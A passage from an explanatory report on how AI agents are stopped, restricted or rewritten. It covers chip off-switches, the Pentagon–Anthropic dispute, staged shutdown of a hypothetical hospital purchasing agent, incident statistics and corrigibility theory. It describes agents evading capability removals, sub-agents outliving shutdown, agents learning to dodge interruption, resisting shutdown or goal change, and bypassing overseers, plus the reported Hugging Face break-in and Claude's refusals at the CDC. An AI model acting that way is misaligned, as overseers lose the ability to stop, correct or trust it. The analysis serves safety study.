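A government usually acts through a company, using an order, a contract or pressure. The export-control directive on Claude Fable 5 was an order. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth instructed his department to put an "any lawful use" clause into every contract for AI services. Pressure alone can be enough. Perez notes that OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 under protest at the US government's request, although the arrangement rested on voluntary agreements.

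When a government acts through a company, it can do no more than that company can. Ordering a developer to stop the hospital agent would achieve nothing if the agent used openly released weights on someone else's servers. The government would have to find the cloud operator or the hospital group and give the order to them. It has more direct control over agents that its own agencies use. When President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products in February 2026, the Department of Homeland Security prepared to block them at its firewall.

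### Off-switches in chips

Some researchers want to build the power to stop AI systems into the chips they run on. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes putting thousands of small "security blocks" into each AI accelerator, the specialized chip that runs large models. Each block would prevent the chip from being used without a valid license. The block would generate a random number, the licensing authority would sign a license that matches it, and the block would check the signature. Because the number changes, the owner could not reuse an old license. Having thousands of blocks guards against tampering, since an attacker with physical access would have to defeat a great many of them.

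Whoever issued the licenses could stop a chip by withholding the next license, even if the cloud operator refused to cooperate. This would halt all work on the chip, including other customers' work, because the blocks have no information about the hospital agent or its goals. Withholding a license also could not rewrite the agent's goals. The program that holds the supplier keys might keep running on an ordinary processor, where it could call a model elsewhere.

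The blocks proposed in Petrie's paper would use standard circuit components, so existing factories could build them into future accelerators, but nobody could add them to the chips already in data centers. The design also concentrates power in whoever holds the signing key, and anyone who stole the key could authorize any chip that depended on it. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, objected to the whole idea in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* (2025), arguing that hard-wired controls would give hackers and hostile states a weakness to exploit. Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips that foreign buyers trust, but the security concern is reasonable.

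### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic went to court over how much control a developer keeps after delivering a model. US defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That fall the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

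Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the department that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and argued that AI allows forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. A senior administration official disagreed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute*, saying that the two categories left considerable gray areas and that the military could not negotiate individual uses with a supplier or have Claude unexpectedly block them. The department said in court that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement, but it insisted that it must decide which uses are safe, according to the California court's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction*.

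On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept or be designated a "supply chain risk", a label the government normally applies to firms tied to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to compel the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that military contractors could no longer do business with it. The formal designations, under two statutes, followed on March 3.

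#### The technical claim

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, set out its reasons in a four-page memo. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or alter its behavior during military operations. The government said in a court filing, quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon files first rebuttal to Anthropic lawsuit*, that the company might do this "either before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if it felt its red lines were being crossed.

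Changing a model during an operation would require access to the running copy. Anthropic submitted evidence that it had no such access, and the government did not rebut it. *When the court said Orwellian*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Thiyagu Ramasamy, the company's head of public sector, testified that Claude ran on a system isolated from outside networks and that Anthropic could not push updates without the Pentagon's action. Axios reported in *Anthropic: No “kill switch” for AI in classified settings* that the company told a federal appeals court in Washington in April that it had no "kill switch" for deployed models. The government later backed away from its claim about access after deployment.

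Every developer shapes its model in training, so it can make changes before delivery. The government argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future model to reflect its own moral and policy judgments. The California court answered that the department tests each model before using it, and that the government had not explained in its record why those tests would fail. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model.

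Tests can miss a problem in any supplier's model, and the court found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its own model.

The government also pointed to cases in which Claude had refused tasks. In 2025 the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which declined some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and outside partners to fix the problem. The refusals show that training can limit what a customer can do with a model, but they are not evidence that Anthropic can access or change an installed copy.

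#### The quarrel over permitted uses

The usage policy for military customers was a contractual limit that Anthropic could not enforce technically, and the company could not directly see how the department used Claude. The department could believe everything Anthropic said about remote access and still object to the policy, because a supplier's rules might restrict a lawful operation. Michael also complained that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in military decisions. He later explained that the company had told officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a red line. Anthropic meant this to allow exceptions, but a commander might reasonably dislike having to call a supplier during an operation.

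Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, that the military faces operational uncertainty when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses. That is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the department switch. But it does not by itself explain why the government had to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

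#### The rulings

The two designations led to separate cases. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26 and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on August 27. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it a fair process. The statute in her case concerns sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic did not fit that description. Her ruling left the department free to choose another AI supplier.

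In April, the D.C. Circuit appeals court refused to suspend the designation under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, while the case continued. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against court interference in military purchasing during a war.

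On September 25 the D.C. Circuit voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. The act covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that manipulation requires no bad motive, and that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. The ETV Bharat report *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes his opinion that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it." The majority also found that the failed contract talks, rather than the company's public statements, had led to the designation.

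Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts because it appears in the statute beside words such as "sabotage". She warned that under the majority's reading, the government could designate any contractor that enforces lawful restrictions the government dislikes. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* adds that the ruling could apply to any software company that can push updates or cut off customers who do not pay.

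The court's majority did not find that Anthropic could control deployed copies of Claude. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the government had abandoned that claim, and that the court relied on Anthropic's role in training and its theoretical ability to supply updates. The firm criticizes the decision, but its account fits the opinion, which emphasizes restrictions built into the model.

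#### The position in November 2026

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the panel had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by November 20. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

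For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and can forbid contractors to use it in defense work. The D.C. Circuit's ruling does not bar other federal agencies from using Claude.

Michael told CNBC on November 20 that Anthropic was still "definitely" a supply chain risk. He cited the company's terms of service, which he said ruled out battlefield management and weapons development (quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). He was describing limits on permitted use, not a power to switch off Claude during an operation, and those limits go beyond the two restrictions in the California record.

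### Reach over the hospital agent

The hospital group has the broadest control over its own agent, but how much of that control it shares depends on how it hosts the agent. The table assumes contracts with no special terms.

| Party and arrangement | Can it stop the agent? | Can it rewrite the agent's goals? | What may it normally do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator, ordinary servers | Yes, through the machine, network or account | Possibly, by editing files on its disks | Suspend service on grounds in the contract, but not edit instructions |
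| Cloud operator, isolated computing | Yes, by the same means | Only by restoring old files, using unprotected data or breaking the isolation | The same |
| Developer, model on its own systems | Yes, until the hospital group connects another model | Yes, by changing the model or adding instructions | Whatever its terms of service allow |
| Developer, fixed copy at the hospitals | No, unless the software needs an online license | Only with a new version that the hospital group installs | Offer or withhold new versions |
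| Developer, openly released weights | No | Only with a new version that the hospital group installs | Enforce the license in court |
| Hospital group | Yes | Yes, through the prompt, notes and settings, and through the weights if it holds them | Both, within the law and its contracts |
| Pharmacist | Single orders or tasks | Only settings that the hospital group has opened to staff | Whatever the hospital group permits |
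| Government | Through a company or hospital that has the reach | Through a company or hospital that has the reach | Whatever the law or a contract allows |

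## How a running agent is stopped, and how stops fail

Almost every party in the hospital example can stop the agent in some way, but each controls only part of what keeps it working. The model, the program, the supplier keys and the orders already sent are in different places, so a complete stop usually takes several steps. The people in charge may take these steps in turn or go straight to the most drastic one, depending on the danger.

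### The stages of stopping

The mildest step is to slow the agent down. The hospital group might cap it at five orders an hour, or hold any order above $2,000 until a pharmacist approves it. The agent keeps the same goals and makes the same mistakes. People have time to catch them, but mistakes below the limit still go through.

To pause the agent, the program stops calling the model and saves the unfinished task. The agent makes no new decisions while paused, but a wholesaler keeps packing any order it has already received, and a timer on another machine may still send the weekly saline order. When the agent resumes, it may act on old stock figures unless the program loads fresh ones.

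Staff can also remove a single capability, such as placing orders, while letting the agent continue useful work, such as reading stock levels. But Perez points out that the agent may retry a blocked request, substitute another tool or send the task through a different channel. An agent that has lost its ordering tool but kept its email account could still order by emailing the wholesaler.

Revoking the agent's credentials is harder to get around, because the suppliers' systems then refuse its key wherever the request comes from. The program can keep running and sending requests that are refused. Some services check a key only at login, so an open session may keep working after the key is revoked. Orders a supplier has already accepted remain valid.

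Engineers isolate the agent by cutting its machine's network connections. The agent can then no longer reach the suppliers, but it may keep changing files on that machine, and sub-agents on other machines keep running. Isolation is useful when nobody yet knows what went wrong, because investigators can still examine the machine's memory and logs.

The last step is to shut down the agent's program or the server it runs on. The model remains available to other customers, and anyone with a copy of the program can start it elsewhere. A monitoring service may also restart the program automatically, as it would after a crash. Cutting the power halts everything on the machine but may corrupt the logs.

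None of these steps reverses what the agent has already done elsewhere, such as sending messages, making payments, placing orders or changing records. Perez calls this the "blind spot" of stopping.

### Safe states and abrupt halts

The industrial machinery standard IEC 60204-1 defines three categories of stop, numbered 0, 1 and 2. A category 0 stop cuts the power immediately, so the machine comes to rest in an uncontrolled way. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down under control, then cuts it once the machine has stopped. A category 2 stop is also controlled, but the power stays on afterward, so the machine can hold its position and resume.

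Switching off an agent's server in the middle of an order resembles a category 0 stop. Letting the program finish and record the current order before an engineer revokes its keys is closer to category 1. A pause that leaves the program and its keys active resembles category 2, and it is only as secure as the control that ends the pause.

An abrupt halt makes sense when the agent's next action is likely to do more harm than leaving its current action unfinished. Otherwise a controlled stop is usually better. For example, when the US Federal Aviation Administration grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes, the order took effect immediately but let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

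A system can also stop without being safe. In July 2013 a railway engineer parked a freight train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. The engineer set too few hand brakes to hold the train, so it also depended on air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire that night, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure leaked, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

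Halting a hospital's purchasing agent could also cause delayed harm. If every ward has three days' supply of heparin, the wards run out by the fourth day unless somebody has taken over the ordering. A safe state for this agent therefore means that no order is half placed, no key can be used or timer triggered without supervision, and a named member of staff is responsible for purchasing. These conditions have to hold for as long as the agent is off.

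### From escalators to agents

Perez compares four patterns of stopping, which he illustrates with an escalator, a process plant, a railway and a distributed AI agent.

Stopping an escalator is the simplest case. The danger is visible, anyone can press the red button, and pressing it usually makes people safer. Even so, people may fail to press it. In February 2026 a man fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Pressing the button without a reason is also a mistake, because it can throw riders off balance.

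A process plant, such as a refinery, is more dangerous to stop because it holds material under heat and pressure. A sudden loss of power can cause an explosion or leak, so trained staff shut the plant down in a fixed order. Automatic systems close valves when a sensor reading crosses a threshold, and many plants also move toward a safe state when a control signal fails. But people still have to interpret the alarms correctly. At DuPont's La Porte plant in Texas in 2014, operators attributed high-pressure alarms to a familiar fault, and a release of toxic gas killed four workers.

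A stopped train endangers the one behind it, so people elsewhere on the line need a warning. In 1898, London's Metropolitan Railway required the guard of a stalled train to walk back at least three-quarters of a mile and lay small explosive charges on the rail. The driver of the next train had to stop on hearing one go off, and to treat the absence of any further signal as a danger signal.

A passenger alarm on a modern British train applies the brakes if the train is at a platform. Between stations it only alerts the driver, who can continue to a place where people can get out safely, so passengers need to know that someone has heard them. When smoke filled a London Underground carriage at Holland Park in 2013, passengers pulled the alarm, noticed little or no response, and began climbing out onto the track.

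Stopping a distributed agent combines these difficulties. Somebody has to notice the danger and decide to act, the steps may have to happen in a particular order, and the command may have to reach several companies. Unlike a train or reactor, the agent may also act to prevent the stop.

### Six ways a stop can fail

Perez describes six scenarios in which a stop fails. In one, an agent that manages investments sells them faster than the owner can read the confirmations. The stop comes too late because it does not reverse completed trades, which are slow and expensive to unwind.

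Sometimes the person present cannot operate the stop mechanism. In Perez's example, an agent lets a connected oven overheat, and the only person there is a child who has no account and does not know how the system works. A clearly marked switch on the oven would help, and Perez proposes that the law require such manual controls on equipment that agents operate.

A stop can also work but leave the damage in place. Perez imagines an agent that diverts electricity to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. Even after someone halts the agent, the plants need days to recover.

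The authorities may lack the evidence to justify stopping an AI system until it is too late, particularly if the system can hide what it is doing. In the most extreme scenario, the system gets around the safeguard on another model's dangerous capabilities and uses them to cause a catastrophe.

Harm can also build up through steps that each look reasonable. An ordinary office assistant might drift far beyond its task without taking any single step that would justify a stop. Software can sometimes detect the pattern in time. Perez cites a test by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which a monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they occurred.

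People may fail to use the stop they have. Pilots must abandon a landing when the approach is unstable, but they do so only about 3% of the time.

#### Actions that cannot be undone

A stop that takes ten minutes cannot prevent an action that becomes final in one second. Perez therefore suggests making certain actions take longer to become final. A bank could hold a transfer before settling it, and a computer could keep deleted files recoverable for a time.

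The hospital group's program could likewise hold large orders for fifteen minutes before sending them. This would sometimes delay a drug that a ward needs immediately, so the rule would need an exception for emergencies. A pharmacist should decide which orders qualify, because an agent that could mark its own orders as urgent could avoid the delay on any order.

#### Sub-agents that outlive their coordinator

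Suppose an engineer ends the main hospital agent's process while its night sub-agent is waiting for price quotes. The sub-agent still has its own supplier key, so it receives the quotes and places the order. It then reports to the main agent, which is no longer running. If the program treats the missing reply as a failed order, it may buy the same drugs again.

One remedy is to treat silence as a danger signal, as the Metropolitan Railway did. Each sub-agent could have a key that expires after five minutes unless the coordinator renews it. Stopping the coordinator would then cut off its sub-agents within five minutes. The hospital group would still need a list of every running sub-agent, because a key might expire halfway through an order.

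No settled practice exists for systems of this kind. In May 2026 Singapore hosted an international AI safety meeting that led to ten principles for managing agents. They include making agents interruptible, giving them only the access they need, and making their actions traceable. The experts involved thought that managing multiple agents needed further research, and concluded that no company or other actor can make agents safe alone.

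### Evidence from reported incidents

To find out how often anyone stops a harmful AI system, Perez studied the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms and near harms. He had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classify 1,400 incidents independently under fixed rules. He resolved their disagreements through a procedure he had registered in advance, which included deciding some cases himself. He then removed 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

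Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or about 80%. In the other 241, companies or other private organizations decided to stop the system in 76 cases, government agencies ordered it stopped in 58 and courts did so in 41. Platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34 cases. A technical cutoff inside the system, the closest thing to the popular idea of a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

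Perez also asked whether anyone could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632 a stop was possible only in principle, which he attributes to missing legal or institutional authority in 506 cases and missing technology in 126.

A stop can fail because no one has the authority to order it. American courts used a program called COMPAS to predict reoffending, and although researchers and litigants documented its inaccuracy and racial skew, no institution existed to review, suspend or withdraw it. Stops also fail when the necessary technology is missing. In a fatal crash in 2016, a Tesla running on Autopilot drove under a white trailer that its cameras did not distinguish from a bright sky.

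The balance between the two depends heavily on the kind of harm and how independently the system acted.

| Incidents in which a stop was possible but absent | Authority missing | Technology missing | Share with authority missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational harm | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Societal harm | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| System did not act as an agent | 467 | 71 | 87% |
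| System assisted a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| System acted as an agent | 5 | 30 | 14% |

Stops were more common for systems that acted as agents (32%) than for those that assisted a human decision (23%) or did neither (18%). Perez classified the system as resisting a stop in only two incidents in the sample. In one, a driverless taxi pulled away from a police officer.

The database collects things that went wrong, so the 80% figure does not show how often attempts to stop AI fail. A company that quietly halts a system before it hurts anyone is unlikely to appear there. The figure also depends on what counts as a stop. Under the study's rules, withdrawing a system after the harm is complete does not count, so a shopping mall that took its security robots off patrol days after one hit a child is recorded as "no stop". Yet Uber's suspension of its self-driving tests after a fatal crash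 in 2018 is recorded as a stop, and it is not obvious how the two cases differ.

The classifications are also uncertain. In 80% of the incidents, the two models' classifications of what had stopped the system matched. Their classifications of whether a stop was feasible matched in only 60%. Perez resolved the disagreements, then checked 24 cases where the models' classifications had matched, chosen mainly because they were difficult or serious, and changed five.

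The finding about missing authority depends partly on a rule Perez set in advance, which assigned deepfakes and similar content spread through platforms to the missing-authority group. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Someone who thought the main obstacle was the lack of reliable filters would classify many of these cases as missing technology.

The study offers little direct evidence about agents like the hospital's. Of the 30 cases in the table's last row that lacked technology, only 6 involved software agents, while 15 involved vehicles, 8 robots and one another system. A car has to recognize a hazard within seconds, whereas a hospital group can revoke a supplier key with tools it already has. The group's main difficulty is more likely to be noticing the problem and coordinating everyone who has to act.

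### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability. Hugging Face's security team noticed the intrusion and stopped it with help from its own agents, without knowing where it came from. According to OpenAI's technical report, the attack lasted from July 11 to 13. Hugging Face made it public on July 16, and on July 20, a week after the attack ended, OpenAI found that its own agents were the likely source.

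Hugging Face could shut the intruders out of its own systems, but it did not control the machines they were running on. OpenAI controlled those machines but did not know that its agents were responsible.

A central switch at OpenAI could have halted all of the roughly 1,200 agents in the test, including those that had not joined the attack. But it would have helped only if somebody at OpenAI had recognized the danger during the attack. A government with its own switch would have had the same problem. Without knowing the source, it could only have ordered every developer to halt its agents, severely disrupting their customers. Even halting the agents in time would not have repaired the systems they had already compromised.

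A narrower stop, closing the agents' shared store of software components, might also have helped. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate, but they communicated through this store, which Perez identifies as another place to intervene. Without it, the agents would have found it harder to coordinate, although each could have continued alone.

### A staged stop of the hospital agent

Suppose a wholesaler changes its catalog unit from single vials to boxes of 25, and the hospital's agent misses the change. At 1:40 a.m., the pharmacist on duty sees a confirmation for 400 boxes of heparin, or 10,000 vials, when the wards needed 400 vials.

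The pharmacist first sets the program to hold every new order for approval. This takes effect at once and does not require an engineer. Two more orders soon appear with the same error, so the pharmacist pauses the agent. The program records the order it is working on, stops calling the model and sends a pause command to each sub-agent. All confirm except the one that handles urgent night orders.

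The pharmacist cannot assume that the silent sub-agent has stopped, so an on-call engineer revokes its supplier keys and then the main agent's. The engineer also switches off the timers for repeat orders, isolates the servers and copies the notes and logs before ending the remaining processes and disabling the service that would restart them. If the agent had appeared to be under an attacker's control, the engineer would have revoked the keys first, even at the risk of leaving an order half finished.

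The orders the agent already placed still need attention. The pharmacist asks each supplier for its list of open orders, because the agent's notes may be incomplete, and compares the lists with current stock. The wholesaler has not yet packed the heparin and agrees to reduce the order to 16 boxes. Canceling it would have left the hospitals short. Another shipment has already left the warehouse, so the hospitals may have to accept and pay for it. The staff also look for standing orders that the agent canceled but did not replace.

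By morning, staff have to take over the purchasing. They need their own supplier accounts, because the agent's keys no longer work, and a copy of the stock records that does not depend on the agent's server. They probably cannot compare hundreds of prices every night, so they begin with drugs that could run out within two days. Perez argues that hospitals should be legally required to maintain a defined minimum service when an AI system stops. To comply, the hospital group would have to choose those drugs in advance and practice ordering them by hand.

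Before restarting the agent, the hospital group needs to correct the unit error and update the agent's records with everything the staff bought or canceled, or the agent may order it again. Any change to its purchasing goals is a separate decision. The group can then reverse the stages of the stop, first letting the agent read stock levels and draft orders without sending them. It should issue new supplier keys only after a pharmacist has checked several nights of drafts.

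## Whether the agent accepts being stopped or rewritten

A hospital group can revoke its agent's supplier keys whether or not the agent cooperates, but cooperation still helps because a cooperative agent pauses when told to, reports its open orders and passes the command to its sub-agents. Rewriting the agent's goal depends on cooperation even more, because the agent keeps working afterward and has to apply the new goal itself.

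Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it accepts correction, including being stopped or rewritten. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) lists four conditions that Nate Soares and colleagues set for corrigibility in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It also tends to repair safety measures that break, and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it as it changes.

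### Why an agent might resist

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) and the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argued that a wide range of goals would give a capable agent a reason to avoid both shutdown and goal change. Such an agent predicts the result of each option and judges it by its current goal. Suppose the hospital agent has learned to buy at the lowest price. It will make no more cheap purchases if somebody switches it off, and it will make expensive ones if somebody changes its goal to buying from domestic suppliers. It would count those expensive purchases as a success after the change, but it decides before the change, when its goal still ranks both outcomes below carrying on.

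The argument does not require the agent to fear death or dislike people. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) quotes Omohundro's description of such drives as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom treated self-preservation and the preservation of present goals as separate tendencies, and they may differ in strength. An agent could object more to being rewritten than to being stopped, because stopping it only ends its work toward its old goal, while a rewritten agent may spend the hospitals' money working against that goal.

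The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow thinks the tendency is weaker than Omohundro and Bostrom suggest. He considers an agent with randomly selected desires and finds that they only bias its choices. According to Clark, the biases favor keeping its present desires and its options open. They do not favor survival, and Gallow concludes that "we should not give better than even odds" to the agent choosing to promote its survival. His analysis therefore gives more reason to expect an agent to resist being rewritten than to resist being stopped.

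Thorstad objects that an agent may have several goals, including respect for what people want. Staying switched on could serve one goal and violate another. Nobody can predict whether the agent would accept being switched off without knowing all its goals and how it weighs them.

Mathematical results support the argument under restrictive assumptions. Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions (rules for scoring outcomes) make it optimal to keep options open, which an agent cannot do once it is shut down. Clark notes that Turner has warned against assuming that trained systems optimize their reward.

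Krakovna and Kramar (2023) extended the argument to goals learned in training. Training covers only some situations, so many reward functions fit it equally well. If one of these functions favors shutdown in a new situation, swapping the value it assigns to being off with the value it assigns to a state the agent can keep returning to produces another function that fits the training just as well. A sufficiently patient agent that had learned this second function would avoid shutdown. The more such states there are, the larger the share of functions that would lead the agent to avoid shutdown.

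This result assumes that training is equally likely to produce any of the functions that fit. Thorstad finds that implausible, because models generalize from what they have learned. His example is a model that has learned not to steal garden snakes, which he would expect to leave an albino snake alone as well.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) described conditions under which an agent benefits from leaving its off switch enabled. In their game, the agent aims to give a person what she wants but is unsure what that is. It can take an action immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her allow it or switch the agent off.

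Suppose the hospital agent is considering moving all six hospitals to a new heparin supplier. It believes that the move is worth +10 to the hospitals with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Switching itself off is worth 0. The expected value of acting immediately is

0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1

If the agent defers to a pharmacist who judges perfectly, she allows the move when it is good and blocks it when it is bad:

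0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7

Deferring is worth 6 more because the pharmacist prevents an expected loss of 6. The agent therefore achieves its own goal better if she can stop it.

Now suppose the pharmacist makes mistakes at rate e, blocking good moves and allowing bad ones equally often. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × (1 − e) × 10 + 0.3 × e × (−20) = 7 − 13e

This exceeds 1 if e is below 6/13 (about 46%), so even a rather unreliable pharmacist is worth consulting when the agent is this unsure.

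An agent certain that a move is worth +10 expects 10 whether it acts or defers to a perfect judge, so it gains nothing by deferring. If the judge is wrong with probability e, deferring is worth only 10 × (1 − e), and the agent does better to bypass her. If the judge is a pharmacist who is wrong one time in ten, the agent does better to bypass her once it is more than about 95% confident that the move is good.

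*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) finds the same pattern in a model where the agent learns a person's preferences from her choices. If she is fully rational, deferring to her is never worse than the alternatives. If she makes mistakes, deferring is never the best choice for an agent with no uncertainty, while for an uncertain agent, whether it is best depends on the case.

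Under these conditions, the agent in the game accepts being stopped. It accepts being rewritten only when the new instructions tell it more about what it already aims to provide. If the pharmacist explains that the hospitals value reliable delivery above price, an agent that aims to serve the hospitals has reason to adopt the correction. It has no such reason to accept an order to serve a wholesaler instead. Clark likewise concludes that the result applies more surely to shutdown than to a change of objective.

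#### Criticisms of the game

In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), the philosopher Sven Neth gives two reasons why an agent might not defer. It might not value learning about the person's preferences, and even if it did, it might not be certain that deferring would reveal them. Benavoli and colleagues answer several published criticisms of the game, but they concede that nobody knows whether an AI would update its beliefs as the theory requires.

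*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the agent must already be trying to serve a human's goals. Designing such an agent is an unsolved problem. The agent must also have a roughly accurate view of the person. Clark cites work by Ryan Carey showing that an agent with mistaken assumptions about the person's values or rationality can resist correction even within this framework.

Private information can also lead even an aligned agent to resist shutdown, as Garber and colleagues showed in a result summarized in *The Oversight Game* (2025). For instance, a hospital agent that has read a recall notice might expect a pharmacist who has not seen it to block the replacement order. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that an agent with another source of information might disable its switch and consult that source before deciding.

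Benavoli and colleagues found a problem with requiring people to choose the better of two model answers, as developers often do when collecting preferences. A pharmacist who has to choose between a cheap supplier and a reliable one, and regards neither as better overall, may answer differently on different days. Her choices then look inconsistent, which gives the agent less reason to defer to her even though her judgment is sound. Benavoli and colleagues would let her answer that she cannot compare the two.

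### Making the agent indifferent

Stuart Armstrong proposed a different approach, *utility indifference*, which compensates the agent for being shut down. Let N be the agent's score for its normal work and S its score for shutting down properly. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown score:

θ = E(N, if nobody presses the button) − E(S, if somebody does)

Here E means the expected value. If the probability of a press is p, the agent's total expected score is

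p × [E(S) + θ] + (1 − p) × E(N) = E(N)

The agent's expected score no longer depends on p, the probability of a press, so the agent gains nothing by making a press more or less likely. A hospital agent that expects 100 points from a normal day and 0 from being off would receive 100 whether or not anyone presses the button.

The same calculation explains the defects that Soares and colleagues identified in 2015. The agent's score depends only on what happens if nobody presses the button, so it plans as if nobody ever will. It has no reason to repair a broken button or give a new sub-agent a way to be stopped. The hospital agent would also have no reason to keep a list of open orders for the staff who take over.

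The agent may even benefit from being stopped at the wrong time. If it could get someone to stop it whenever a shortage was coming, the days it kept running would look better on average, and its expected score would rise. Clark writes that Soares and colleagues showed that designing an agent that stays indifferent to correction remains an unsolved problem.

In principle, indifference can work for both shutdown and goal changes, because the designer can replace the shutdown score with a score for pursuing a new goal. But indifference only removes a reason to resist, so an agent indifferent to a rewrite may still neglect the preparations needed for the rewrite to succeed.

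#### Safe interruptibility

Interrupting an agent during training can teach it to avoid being interrupted. Suppose a pharmacist halts the hospital agent whenever it tries to order from a supplier with a bad safety record, and each halt reduces its reward. The agent might learn, for example, to place those orders at night, when nobody is watching.

Orseau and Armstrong (2016) call a learning algorithm *safely interruptible* if repeated interruptions do not change the behavior it eventually learns. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method, has this property. Q-learning estimates the value of each action by assuming that the agent will act as well as possible afterward, so a forced halt does not lower the estimate. Sarsa, another standard method, needs a modification to be safely interruptible because it learns from what the agent actually does next.

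The guarantee applies to particular algorithms and to what they learn in the long run. It ensures that an agent accepts repeated, temporary stops during learning, but not that it accepts being rewritten. It also does not cover an agent that foresees a particular stop and plans around it.

### Thornley's theorems

The philosopher Elliott Thornley asks for an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, does not try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that these requirements conflict under fairly ordinary assumptions.

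His first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen while it runs to what it expects after shutdown, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will try to cause one. It leaves the button alone only when it has no preference between the two.

The theorem rests on six assumptions, most of them familiar from decision theory. One, for example, is that an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The most contested assumption is that the agent cares only about results, not about whether it tampered with the button along the way.

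A further theorem shows that an agent able to distinguish outcomes finely enough to be useful will often have a preference about whether the shutdown button is pressed. Thornley also found that patient agents will sacrifice more now to influence the button, because they give more weight to later gains.

Thorstad replies that the first theorem describes an agent that nobody has asked to stop. A request gives the agent evidence that something may be wrong, and an agent that cares about people's wishes will no longer be indifferent to tampering. He compares the agent to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when told to. Thorstad accepts that a future agent might ignore such requests, but only if it badly misunderstood human wishes or cared little about them, and the theorem establishes neither condition.

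#### Incomplete preferences

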